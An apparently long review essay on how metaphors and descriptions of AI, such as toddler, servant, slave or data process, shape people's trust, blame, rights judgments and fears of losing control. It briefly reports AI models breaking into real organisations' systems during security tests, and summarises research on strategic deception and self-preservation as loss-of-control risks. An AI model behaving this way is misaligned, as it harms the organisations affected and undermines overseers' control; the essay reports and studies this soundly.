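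Psychologists have opposing theories about how a description affects people's opinion of the thing described. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so a flattering description improves their opinion. According to contrast theory, a flattering description disappoints them because they notice the gap between what they expected and what they got.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the two theories with a travel-booking chatbot. They told participants that it was "modeled after" a character, and chose four characters that differed in warmth and competence:

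- a toddler (warm, not competent)
- an inexperienced teenager (neither)
- a trained professional travel assistant (both)
- a shrewd travel executive (competent, not warm)

A comparison group read no metaphor. Everyone then chatted with a bot, played by one of five customer-support workers, to book flights and a hotel. The workers did not know which description each participant had read. The researchers excluded participants who suspected the bot was a person, which left 140.

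The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5, combining the two metaphors at each level of competence.

| Rating | Low-competence metaphor | High-competence metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The metaphors raised or lowered expectations as intended, but the order reversed after the chat, as people who had expected a toddler or a teenager were pleasantly surprised. This supports contrast theory for competence. The results for warmth lean towards assimilation, since people who had heard a warm metaphor were more willing to cooperate and chatted for about four minutes longer.

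A second study with 120 new participants tested metaphors for more levels of competence, from a toddler to a trained professional. Participants were most willing to keep using the bot when it was described as a toddler (4.42) and least willing when it was described as a professional (3.35). The differences between the other metaphors were not statistically significant, so the benefit may come from the toddler metaphor, which is extreme and slightly comic, rather than from modest descriptions in general.

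These effects are much larger than those in the experiments on reading. The gap in willingness to keep using the bot corresponds to a *d* of about 0.7, compared with an average of 0.11 in the political studies. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because each level of competence had only 56 people. Khadpe and colleagues state that 25 people per group would be enough to detect a very small effect, but detecting an effect of the size they name would take almost 5,000 people in total. Still, the second study found a similar pattern, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

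The phrase "modeled after" may also have made the effect larger, because participants could take it as a fact about how the developers designed the bot and what it could do. The metaphor would then lead them to expect a certain level of quality, which they checked a few minutes later. Calling an AI a servant or a god doesn't predict anything that a participant could test by booking a hotel. The paper mentions "an experienced butler" as an example of a metaphor for AI, but the experiment did not include one.

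A third study found that low-competence metaphors made people less interested in trying the bot. Eighty people each read one of the four original descriptions, without using the bot, and rated their interest in trying it. The average rating was 2.95 for the competent characters and 1.50 for the others. The same metaphor can therefore make an AI system more or less attractive depending on whether researchers ask people before or after they use it.

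### Expectations of newer chatbots

In the 2020 experiment, customer-support workers played the chatbot, so every participant was dealing with a human. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used real language models. They assigned each of 162 people to one of six models from the GPT and Claude families and showed each person a page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Participants then worked with the model on an image, a message to an employer and a set of humorous acronyms.

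Before using the model, people who had seen an overstated description rated its intelligence at an average of 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for people who had seen an understated one (*d* = 0.66). After use, the two groups' ratings were closer but still differed. Khadpe and colleagues also found that people correct their expectations, but in that earlier experiment they overcorrected, and the humbler description ended up with the better ratings.

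The difference may come from how far the AI's performance was from what people expected. A human travel agent is much better than a toddler, whereas someone who expects GPT-3.5 and gets GPT-5 may not notice much difference while writing a short message. People in the overstated group were also using weaker models on average, because a description can only overstate a model that is not the best in its family. Their ratings were still higher, which makes the effect of the description more impressive.

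The descriptions changed how people worked but not the quality of their results, which depended on the model they actually had. On the acronym task, people who thought they had a strong model sent more and shorter messages and submitted answers closer to the model's own wording. The descriptions were literal, sometimes false claims about capability, so the study is evidence about expectations in general and only indirectly about metaphors.

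### Caring, manipulative or without motives

Servant and deity metaphors suggest more about an AI's motives than about its competence. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) compared three descriptions of a mental health chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers told each of 310 people either that the chatbot cared about their well-being, that it would try to deceive them or that it had no motives. Participants then talked to it for about half an hour. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and half used a version of ELIZA, a much simpler 1960s program.

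Afterwards, 88% of those who had heard that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those who had heard that it had no motives. Only 44% of those who had heard that it was manipulative believed it. People in the caring group also rated its mental health advice as more effective. In an interview for ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn compares this to a placebo, which helps because the patient expects it to.

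The 44% figure is the most relevant to judgments of risk, because it means that more than half of participants did not believe a direct warning that the AI they were about to talk to meant to deceive them. A metaphor only implies such motives, so it might convince even fewer people. But participants had a reason to doubt the warning, since a university is unlikely to offer people a malicious therapist. They might take the same warning more seriously from a newspaper.

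Descriptions also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, it replied more positively, and the difference grew as they talked. The effect of the descriptions was stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. MIT News calls this a feedback loop, and it can make a description partly true. Someone who is suspicious of a chatbot may get colder answers and take them as confirmation. Experiments in which people only read about AI can't produce this effect, so they may underestimate how descriptions affect people who use the system. Khadpe and colleagues found no such change in vocabulary, perhaps because booking a flight involves little emotion and they had told the workers to reply neutrally.

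As with the travel bot, the descriptions were literal claims. Telling people that an AI intends to deceive them gives them information, true or false, and it would be strange if they ignored it. The experiment shows that beliefs about motives affect trust. It did not test whether a word like "servant" or "god" can create such beliefs.

### From trust and blame to control, rights and risk

Only Hou and colleagues asked about control and risk as policy questions. Their statements and questions about losing control, AI's effect on society and safety testing all concern AI in general. But they measure what people expect to happen, not what people think governments or companies should do.

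The Dr. AI experiment measured blame, which has some bearing on control because people who hold a company responsible may also want it to supervise its system more closely, but the researchers did not ask about supervision. Inie and colleagues measured only relative trust, and Morabito and colleagues measured only how useful and intelligent people found a model. Pataranutaporn and colleagues came closer to measuring judgments about risk by asking people whether they believed a chatbot was manipulative, but their question concerned only one system and its user.

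None of the experiments measured judgments about AI rights. The closest measure was a question in the travel-bot study about how likely people would be to help the AI, which the researchers adapted from work on attitudes to stereotyped groups. People were more willing to cooperate with and help the bot when they had heard it was like a toddler. They may have felt protective towards it, or they may have liked it because it had just found them a good hotel.

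## AI described as data processing that people control

Those experiments tested whether wording matters, whereas FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) looked for wording that would lead the public to views the organisation had already chosen. FrameWorks, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, wanted people to see AI as something that humans build, that reproduces society's biases and that governments can regulate, and to worry less about machines taking over.

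### Hammers, fortune tellers and robots

Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021) began the research for *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* by asking 11 researchers and advocates in interviews what the public should understand. They then interviewed 25 members of the public for two hours each to find out what they already understood.

Interviewees tended to assume that AI would keep improving until it replaced people or, at the extreme, until robots took over the world. When they talked about prediction, they treated AI more like a fortune teller who can see a crime or a disease coming.

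They also compared technology to spoons and hammers and concluded, as the tool metaphor suggests, that if AI does harm, someone has misused it. Conklin and colleagues considered this another obstacle, because it led people to favour training for users and to trust technology companies to regulate themselves. The institute therefore needed a description that showed people in control of AI but drew attention to those who design the system, choose its data and profit from it, as well as to its users.

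### From interviews to surveys

In December 2022 the institute tested seven comparisons, including an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game, in short interviews with 50 people. A pilot survey of 250 Prolific users tested five definitions of AI. In August 2023, six groups of six people discussed definitions, values such as justice, and examples of AI in policing, child welfare and health care. Another 50 people gave interviews in August 2024.

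The three survey experiments had 7,867 adult participants (1,557, 2,931 and 3,379). Some participants read nothing, while the others read one of 32 short texts, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Everyone then answered questions about bias in AI, common misconceptions, support for regulation and whether the government, companies or society could reduce bias.

The FrameWorks Institute says the surveys took place between July 2022 and March 2023. This is hard to reconcile with what it says elsewhere, that all the testing began in December 2022 and that it refined the survey texts after the discussion groups. The dates matter because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so participants in the first survey may never have used a chatbot.

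### A definition that denies consciousness

The institute advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". This description is literal, though it also rejects the comparison with a human mind.

According to the institute, the definition led people in the discussion groups and interviews to stop describing AI as an outside force that was taking over society and start describing it as a technology that humans can control. Some who had earlier argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over seemed reassured to hear that it has no consciousness.

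This finding is mainly qualitative. The institute does not report how many people changed their minds, and it had no comparison groups that discussed AI without the definition. People may also be reluctant to insist that AI will take over when a researcher has just shown them a statement that seems to imply it won't.

The pilot survey has a similar weakness. Participants answered nine questions about AI, read one of the five definitions and answered the same questions again. Their answers improved by the institute's standards, and 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. But the survey had no comparison group that read no definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions a second time. The institute also reports that the definition that mentions consciousness changed more people's understanding than any other. About 50 people read each definition, and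 only about 50 in the whole survey reported a change, so that ranking probably depends on a dozen or so people.

The institute ran a better test but published no figures from it. In its first survey experiment, one group read the basic definition, another read the version about consciousness and a third read nothing. The questions included whether AI can develop a consciousness and whether it needs human input, so comparing the groups' answers would show whether the definition changes such beliefs. The institute reports only that a definition alone did not seem enough to convince people that AI can be biased.

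None of the surveys asked whether AI might take over or escape human control. Hou and colleagues did ask about losing control, and found that answers did not detectably differ whether the wording presented AI as an agent or as a machine.

The definition also has implications for rights, because people who accept that AI isn't conscious will probably conclude that nobody owes it anything. Many people in the AIMS survey were unsure whether any AI was sentient, and the definition incidentally answers that question for them. The institute did not ask participants how people should treat AI, so it's unclear whether the definition affected their views on this.

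### Echoes and amplifiers

To explain bias, the institute recommends saying that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" the biases in its data. Both metaphors have much the same implications as the tool metaphor, although they differ slightly on control. An amplifier has a volume knob and someone who set it up. Changing an echo means changing the original sound, which suggests reforming society or its data more than restricting the system.

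The institute scored answers from 0 to 100. Its graphs label the differences between groups as percentage changes, but the differences are probably points on this scale. The table shows the published results for the two metaphors, each compared with the group that read nothing. "Marginal" means a *p*-value between 0.05 and 0.10.

| Text | Belief | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 | Not significant |
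| Echo and power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 | Significant |
| Amplifier | AI is unbiased | −3.99 | Significant |
| Amplifier | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 | Marginal |

The echo metaphor had no clear effect by itself. The version that did have an effect also included a literal claim about society, that the powerful have "lots of control" and everyone else very little. That claim may have changed people's answers on its own. The same survey included two texts that described a system rigged by the rich or by corporations without mentioning an echo, but the institute published no figures for them. It acknowledges that the echo metaphor works best when combined with a message about power.

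Comparing these texts with no text at all makes it difficult to separate the effect of the metaphor from the effect of the information. In the third survey, everyone who read an echo or amplifier text also read the definition of AI, the line about consciousness, a statement that humans are closely involved and a statement that AI can cause "real harm". If they then agreed more strongly that biased AI causes harm, they may have been repeating what they had just read. In the second survey, one of two texts based on the saying "garbage in, garbage out" raised agreement with a statement about harm by 7.24 points, more than any of the echo or amplifier results. Explaining where bias comes from may therefore be enough to raise agreement, without an echo or amplifier metaphor.

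The third survey included a good test of the metaphors. Its simplest echo and amplifier texts are almost identical, except that AI results echo society's biases in one and amplify them in the other. As in the crime experiments, a difference between the groups that read them would be fairly good evidence that the metaphor mattered. But the institute compared each group only with people who had read nothing, and it published different outcomes for the two metaphors, so readers can't compare the groups themselves.

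The groups were also fairly small. If the 3,379 participants in the third survey were divided evenly among its 14 texts and the comparison group, each group had about 225 people. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.26, which is more than twice the average effect of metaphors in the political studies that Brugman and colleagues combined.

### Many tests and missing results

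The questionnaire in the third survey appears to produce at least nine scores, which makes 126 comparisons for 14 texts. If none of the texts had any effect, we would still expect about six significant differences and another six marginal ones. The institute doesn't describe any correction for this. It says it doesn't usually base recommendations on marginal effects, but considers them when looking for broader patterns.

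Adjusting for the number of statistical tests can change a result substantially. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, preregistered 69 hypotheses about the effects of news headlines and made this adjustment. In one experiment, headlines about existential risk seemed to make people think that AI's immediate harms were more likely, but the *p*-value rose from 0.03 to 0.37 after the adjustment.

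The institute published graphs only of data that support its recommendations. For example, it tested four amplifier texts but gave a single figure for each belief, without saying which text it came from. Readers therefore can't tell whether the other texts had similar effects or none.

The missing results on regulation matter most for judgments about control. All three surveys asked about policies such as creating a federal body to regulate AI, which is close to asking who should restrain it, but none of the graphs shows a change in support for these policies. The most likely explanation is that the recommended texts had no clear effect on support, although the institute may have had other reasons for leaving the results out.

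The closest published result comes from two texts that described the people who choose the data, design and test the system, and interpret its results. The texts lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.42 and 6.23 points, though one of these differences was only marginal. But this is a belief about how AI works, and someone can accept that engineers are involved at every stage and still oppose regulation.

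### Whether the description is accurate

Even if the definition reduces fears of a takeover, that doesn't make it accurate, because a description can reassure people whether or not it is true. The institute tends not to separate the definition's accuracy from its effect on people's fears. It says that existential fears come with the "misconception" that AI resembles human intelligence, and it counts moving the conversation away from "unrealized dystopian concerns" as a success.

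The people who felt reassured seem to have inferred that AI won't take over because it isn't conscious. This doesn't follow, because a system that pursues the wrong goal could be dangerous without having any experiences. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. Consciousness is not one of the eight. "Situational awareness" is, but it refers to the information a system has about itself and its circumstances, not to whether it feels anything.

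Uuk and colleagues considered only systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a term they use for the direction and quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Most of the evidence pointed towards danger but came from artificial settings that may not predict how AI behaves in ordinary use.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that many experts take the possibility seriously, although their estimates of its likelihood vary greatly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in several rounds, and the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. On average, those who rated AI misalignment gave it a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective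 precautions. However, $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than a takeover.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, provides evidence for both sides. It describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless and misaligned, but found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they did.

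The institute's priorities also have support among experts. Those surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave the concentration of power an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe despite precautions, slightly more than they gave misalignment. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers at University College London asked roughly 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use. But those who named a different worry didn't necessarily dismiss loss of control as a misconception, and bias, at 4.5%, was only slightly more common than alignment and control.

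The definition is also more accurate for some kinds of AI than for others. The institute focused on predictive systems, such as those that estimate children's risk of entering foster care. "A computer process that finds patterns in data" describes such a system reasonably well. It is less informative about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. According to one survey text, humans must interpret AI results and put them to use, but this is no longer generally true. Most of the fieldwork predates today's agents, and people who use them may find the definition less convincing.

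The FrameWorks Institute acknowledges that its definition leaves out technical detail and warns that the definition may encourage the belief that AI is objective. Its later advice is less cautious. In *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, the institute recommends against leading with stories of AI as an unstoppable force. People who worry about losing control of AI can accept that advice, since many of them want governments or companies to prevent that loss. But the institute also claims that AI "is not an independent force" and tells campaigners not to describe AI as having its own intentions or agency. Campaigners who followed that instruction would find it hard to explain what loss of control means.

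### Whether one fear crowds out another

The institute plays down fears of a takeover because it believes that people pay less attention to bias and to the people behind the technology when they see AI and humans as opponents. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this idea in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read no headlines.

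The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but a larger experiment did not replicate this. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

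These results aren't conclusive, because a few headlines may not have the same effect as a lifetime of films about robot uprisings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the results also leave open whether stories about existential risk draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms. But the results give campaigners little reason to think they must reduce people's fear of a takeover before they can interest them in bias.

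Campaigners could also describe loss of control as a real danger that people can prevent. None of the institute's 32 survey texts did this, so its research can't show whether fear of a takeover makes people give up on regulating AI or want more regulation.

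## AI as a servant or slave

A servant has a mind but takes orders, which distinguishes it from both a computer process and an independent force. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the most familiar word for such a machine, "robot", in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, taking it from *robota*, "forced labour". Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, regrets that people no longer hear that meaning in the word. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers who look like people. A visitor, Helena Glory, wants to free them, and they later rise up and kill almost everyone. People who discuss AI as a servant still disagree about whether it can be wronged and whether it might revolt.

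### "Servants you own"

The best-known case for the metaphor comes from the computer scientist Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She asked how people should think about their relationship with artificial companions, including digital assistants without a body. Her answer was that companies should build and sell them as slaves, and that the law should treat them that way too. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", not people you own. She made four main claims:

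- Having servants is useful and acceptable if it dehumanises nobody.
- A robot can serve without being a person.
- People are right to own robots.
- Nobody should let owners believe that their robots are persons.

The last claim rests partly on Bryson's fear that people would waste their limited time for relationships on machines because machines are more predictable and less risky than other people. She allowed that a robot's company might help some isolated people. But she had also seen how easily people feel obligations to machines. In the 1990s, well-educated colleagues told her that it would be unethical to unplug a humanoid robot that didn't work.

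Bryson's other worry was that if people blame the machine for damage instead of its operator or manufacturer, the organisation behind it escapes responsibility. She compared this to blaming low-ranking soldiers for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and ignoring the chain of command. In the ambulance example, a city that describes its dispatch system as a person could blame the system, rather than its own managers, for a fatal delay.

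Bryson thought that owners would owe their robots nothing only if builders designed them that way. She said builders should back up a robot's memories continuously, mass-produce its body and avoid making it able to suffer, so that nobody hesitates between saving a robot and saving a human from a fire. For people who dislike the idea of having a servant, she suggested thinking of the robot as an extension of their own mind.

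The robot slave Bryson describes is really a tool, with no reason to revolt because people choose its goals. According to Navon, she started using the word "slave" only after she had failed to persuade people with other words that they could switch a robot off.

Bryson's weakest claim today is that people determine a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it learns. Companies now train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour, and the results can surprise them, as when Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. This is no reason to blame the models instead of the company, so her argument about responsibility still holds. But her readers can no longer assume that a machine will pursue only its owner's goals.

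### What the word brings with it

Birhane and van Dijk, whose objection Navon discusses, argue that "slave" has the opposite of the effect Bryson wanted. The word applies to human beings, so calling a robot a slave suggests that it is a person who can be enslaved. It also casts the user as a slaveholder. Bryson and these critics all want people to stop treating machines as persons, and they disagree only about what readers will infer from the word.

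Bryson later conceded part of the point. In a 2020 essay that Navon quotes, she called the title a mistake because she had assumed that "everyone was sensitive to the truth that you can't own people". Since people can't be owned, she took "slave" to mean something other than a person, but many readers still thought of a person. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how little control writers have over the associations a metaphor brings to mind.

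Another objection is that even if a robot feels nothing, an owner who gives orders all day to a thing that looks and talks like a person may get used to domination. Kant similarly argued that a man who has his faithful dog shot when it can no longer work does the dog no wrong but damages his own capacity for kindness. Navon adds the testimony of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist. Douglass described a mistress who was warm and charitable when he first came to her house, and said that slaveholding made her fierce.

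Douglass's account is strong evidence about human slavery, but it may not apply to robots. His mistress had to suppress her sympathy for a real person and learn to treat him as property. Navon argues that doing so damaged her, and that a machine programmed to obey never gives its owner a reason to use force. But shouting at a voice assistant could become a habit even though it involves no force. Philosophers disagree about whether such habits affect how people treat one another, and they would need to observe owners to settle the question.

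The oldest objection to treating AI as a servant or slave is that it might revolt. LaGrandeur, another critic whom Navon answers, applies Aristotle's warning about powerful slaves to AI. Navon replies that a machine without a will can't rebel. But LaGrandeur also argues that people can lose control without a rebellion, by delegating so much to their systems that they stop understanding what the systems do. After ten years with an excellent dispatch system, the ambulance dispatchers might no longer know the city well enough to overrule it. This danger grows as the system gets better at its job, so making it obedient doesn't prevent the problem. Navon accepts the danger in exchange for relief from work, and points out that it comes with any kind of automation, whatever people call the machines.

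### Courtesy towards property

Navon proposes a position between treating robots as appliances and treating them as companions. The proposal covers only robots without consciousness. They remain property, but their owners should treat them decently for the sake of the owners' own character.

Navon's model is a passage on slaves by the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides. The law of the time let masters work certain slaves relentlessly, but Maimonides urged masters to feed their slaves before themselves, avoid shaming them physically or verbally, speak to them calmly and listen to their complaints. The advice about food doesn't apply to robots, but an owner can still say "please" to a robot and refrain from hitting it. Navon also wants manufacturers to program robots to object when their owners abuse them.

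Navon recommends good manners toward robots but keeps the word "slave" because it is repugnant. People who feel they have a real friendship with a robot would have to admit that they are keeping a friend in slavery. Since they can't accept that, Navon expects them to remember that the robot is a machine.

This argument depends on people finding the word "slave" hard to bear, yet Navon goes on to recommend "servant" because it is less inflammatory. If revulsion reminds people that they are dealing with a machine, the milder word should be a weaker reminder. Good manners toward robots may also have the opposite effect, since an owner who listens patiently to a robot's complaints is practising treating it as a person.

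Navon therefore expects the word "slave" to make people see the machine as less like a person, while Birhane and van Dijk expect the opposite. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same description of a robot, varying only whether they call it a slave, a servant or an assistant, and asking whether it has feelings and what its owner owes it.

### Servants and partners in marketing experiments

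No known experiment has randomly assigned people to read a description of AI as a "slave", and none has done so with "servant" and then measured judgments about rights or the dangers of AI. The experiments that present AI as a servant come from marketing research on how customers react to products.

*Three Essays on Consumer Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2021) reports four experiments that presented a virtual assistant as either a partner or a servant. People felt that a partner was more a part of themselves than a servant was. They were also less inclined to take credit for a partner's successes and blame it for failures. But after a failure, they were less willing to use a partner again, apparently because the failure made them doubt their own ability to work with it. The published version, *Falling out with AI-buddies* (Huang, Laporte and colleagues, 2025), adds that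 drawing attention to the assistant's ability to learn reduced this effect.

Of these outcomes, blame comes closest to a judgment about control. People with a "servant" blamed themselves less for a failure than people with a "partner" did, which fits the idea that bad service is the servant's fault. But as with the war and race metaphors for climate change, the comparison doesn't show which metaphor caused the difference. "Partner" could make people feel jointly responsible while "servant" changes nothing.

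Liu, Mei and Zhu varied the AI's autonomy as well as its role in three experiments with 960 people. Participants preferred highly autonomous products as servants and less autonomous ones as partners. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how far people could think of the product as an extension of themselves. Another possible explanation is that a subordinate role makes an autonomous machine less worrying, which would matter a great deal for judgments of risk, but they measured opinions of products, not fear of AI.

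Other marketing studies are less relevant to this subject. *Exploring the Impact of Human-Computer Interaction on Service Robot Adoption Intention* compares partner and master–servant roles for service robots, but it measures willingness to adopt them. *Master-Servant-Partner interaction styles with artificial intelligence chatbots and perceived value co-creation*, by Rajesh, Rajaguru and colleagues, examines how much value online shoppers feel they create with a chatbot.

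There is better evidence that people already think of AI in roughly this way. In *Servant by default?* (2023), 729 frequent users of conversational AI such as Amazon's Alexa saw their relationship with it more as master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship. When Americans chose their own metaphors for AI, only 8% of the metaphors were assistants, but the question was about how AI works, not about people's relationship with it. *AI Communication Tone and Consumer Judgment* suggests that paying for an AI encourages people to see it as a servant, because customers expect what they pay for to do as they ask.

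### Eleven rights in three wordings

Researchers know more about what people think AI is owed and how easily wording changes their answers. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima, Kim and colleagues asked 1,270 American users of Mechanical Turk about eleven rights that future AI systems and robots might have. The team included the rights to choose an occupation and to be paid because slaves had neither.

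Each right appeared in one of three wordings, chosen at random. The indirect wording described what others may or may not do, as in "No one can coerce AI programs to complete any work". The direct wording made the AI or robot the subject, as in "Robots should receive payment for their work". The explicit wording added the word "right". Participants rated all eleven statements, read cards about legal rights and then rated a second set.

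The table shows average support on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The last column shows which wording stood out in the first round and by how much, in a measure almost identical to Cohen's *d*. Where one wording differed from both others, the figure is the smaller of the two differences.

| Right | Before cards | After cards | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruelty | 0.17 | 0.21 | Explicit lower (0.39) |
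| Free speech | −0.39 | −0.18 | Explicit lower (0.18) |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 | Explicit higher (0.18) |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 | Explicit lower (0.18) |
| Choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 | Indirect higher (0.36) |
| Pay | −0.80 | −0.51 | Explicit higher (0.08) |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 | Explicit lower (0.07) |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 | Indirect higher (0.20) |
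| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 | Indirect higher (0.46) |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 | Indirect lower (0.21) |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 | Indirect higher (0.16) |

Lima and colleagues found that people opposed every right except protection from cruelty, and that support for even this protection was lower when the statement called it a right. They infer that people object to cruelty but don't think a right is the proper remedy. This is close to Bryson's view that people have obligations regarding robots but not to them, and to Navon's view that decency protects the owner's character.

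Some of these effects are large compared with those of most metaphors, but the wordings often changed the proposal. "Valid contracts can have robots as parties" sounds like a statement about what the law allows, and someone could agree with it without wanting robots to sign contracts. "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" rules out switching one off even in an emergency, which may be why the indirect wording lowered support for a right to life while raising it for several other rights. Lima and colleagues compare their findings to the influence of metaphors on lawmaking, but none of the three wordings is a metaphor, so the study is better evidence about how to write survey questions than about metaphors.

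The cards come closer to the slave metaphor. There were four sets, and each participant read one:

- Examples of non-human holders of rights, such as companies and a river in New Zealand, had the largest effect on support (0.44).
- An explanation that the law doesn't reserve rights for humans came next (0.28).
- A set on scholars' disagreements about who qualifies for rights had a small effect (0.14).
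- Examples of humans with limited rights, namely slaves, women and children, had the smallest effect (0.13).

If comparing AI to slaves made people see its lack of rights as an injustice, the last set should have done much better. Lima and colleagues suggest that participants saw no connection between past injustices to humans and the position of machines. The cards also never stated that AI *is* a slave, and the examples may have worked against one another, because a society that was terribly wrong to deny rights to slaves can still have good reasons to withhold some rights from children.

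The study had no group that answered twice without reading any cards, so part of each change may come from repetition or from guessing what the researchers hoped for. All four sets of cards leaned towards rights, so guessing would have moved opinions towards support, the same consistent pattern that Lima and colleagues cite as a reason to think guessing is unlikely. The gap between companies and slaves is more trustworthy, because everyone in that comparison answered twice.

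The researchers repeated the study with 164 people whom the survey company Qualtrics chose to match the American population in age, gender and region. The order of the rights was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86 before the cards and 0.66 after them. With only about 55 people per wording, this sample was too small to reliably detect differences below about 0.5, and every wording effect in the table is smaller than that. It therefore supports the ranking of the rights but can't confirm that wording matters.

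### Which AIs it seems wrong to harm

Another experiment examined which qualities make people care about an AI. Researchers showed 1,163 Americans thirteen pairs of imaginary AIs and had them choose which AI in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The AIs varied in eleven features, and each participant saw seven of them.

Moral judgment had the largest effect, with people 24 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that acted to a great extent on judgments of right and wrong than one that did not act on them at all. Expressing emotions added 22 points, recognising emotions 18, cooperating with humans 18 and having a human-like body instead of no body 16. Acting without human control added only 11 points. Working for a business instead of providing companionship made people 10 points less likely to choose an AI.

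A traditional servant would have some of these features but lack others. A good butler is cooperative and notices how people feel, but he hides his own feelings, acts on instructions and is there to work. The metaphor could therefore raise or lower moral consideration for AI, depending on which qualities it brings to mind.

The researchers suggest that people feel threatened by AI and give the most consideration to AIs that seem to mean well. If so, a contented servant would get more sympathy than a resentful slave, even though the slave is treated worse. The experiment can't measure how much sympathy either would get, because participants had to choose one AI from each pair even if they saw nothing wrong with harming both.

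### Feeling without freedom

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments that come closest to testing the servant metaphor, though they don't use the word "servant". The experiments separated autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI usually combine the two. A servant in the traditional sense has feelings but little freedom, so it matters which quality makes people care about an AI and which makes them afraid of it.

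In three pilot studies with 374 Americans, participants associated autonomy with independence and choosing one's own goals, and sentience with emotions, pain, pleasure and awareness. They associated free will with both. The researchers then ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people recruited through Prolific.

Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information. The descriptions varied in whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. The autonomous Corion can turn itself on at any time, and when a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature, it gives up its calculations to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous one stays off until someone needs a new calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze, and the non-sentient one feels nothing. Everyone then read that Corion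 was blamed for a mistake at work and had to do overtime while its colleagues stopped.

The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy and the second (256) only sentience. The third (741) and fourth (1,451) varied both, so Corion had both qualities, one or neither. The fourth also left out the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they reminded people of ideas they already had.

After rating Corion's mind, participants answered questions about robots and AI in general. The table shows how much each quality changed their answers, measured as Cohen's *d*. The figures for the third and fourth experiments are approximate, calculated from the published test statistics. An asterisk marks a significant difference, and "≈ 0" means less than 0.07 in either direction.

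| Outcome | Autonomy, exp. 1 | Autonomy, exp. 3 | Autonomy, exp. 4 | Sentience, exp. 2 | Sentience, exp. 3 | Sentience, exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deserves good treatment | 0.44* | 0.22* | 0.24* | 0.24 | 0.41* | 0.28* |
| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33* | 0.14 | 0.18* | 0.26* | 0.26* | 0.24* |
| AI may harm people | 0.28* | 0.24* | 0.11* | 0.32* | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.30* | −0.15* | ≈ 0 |

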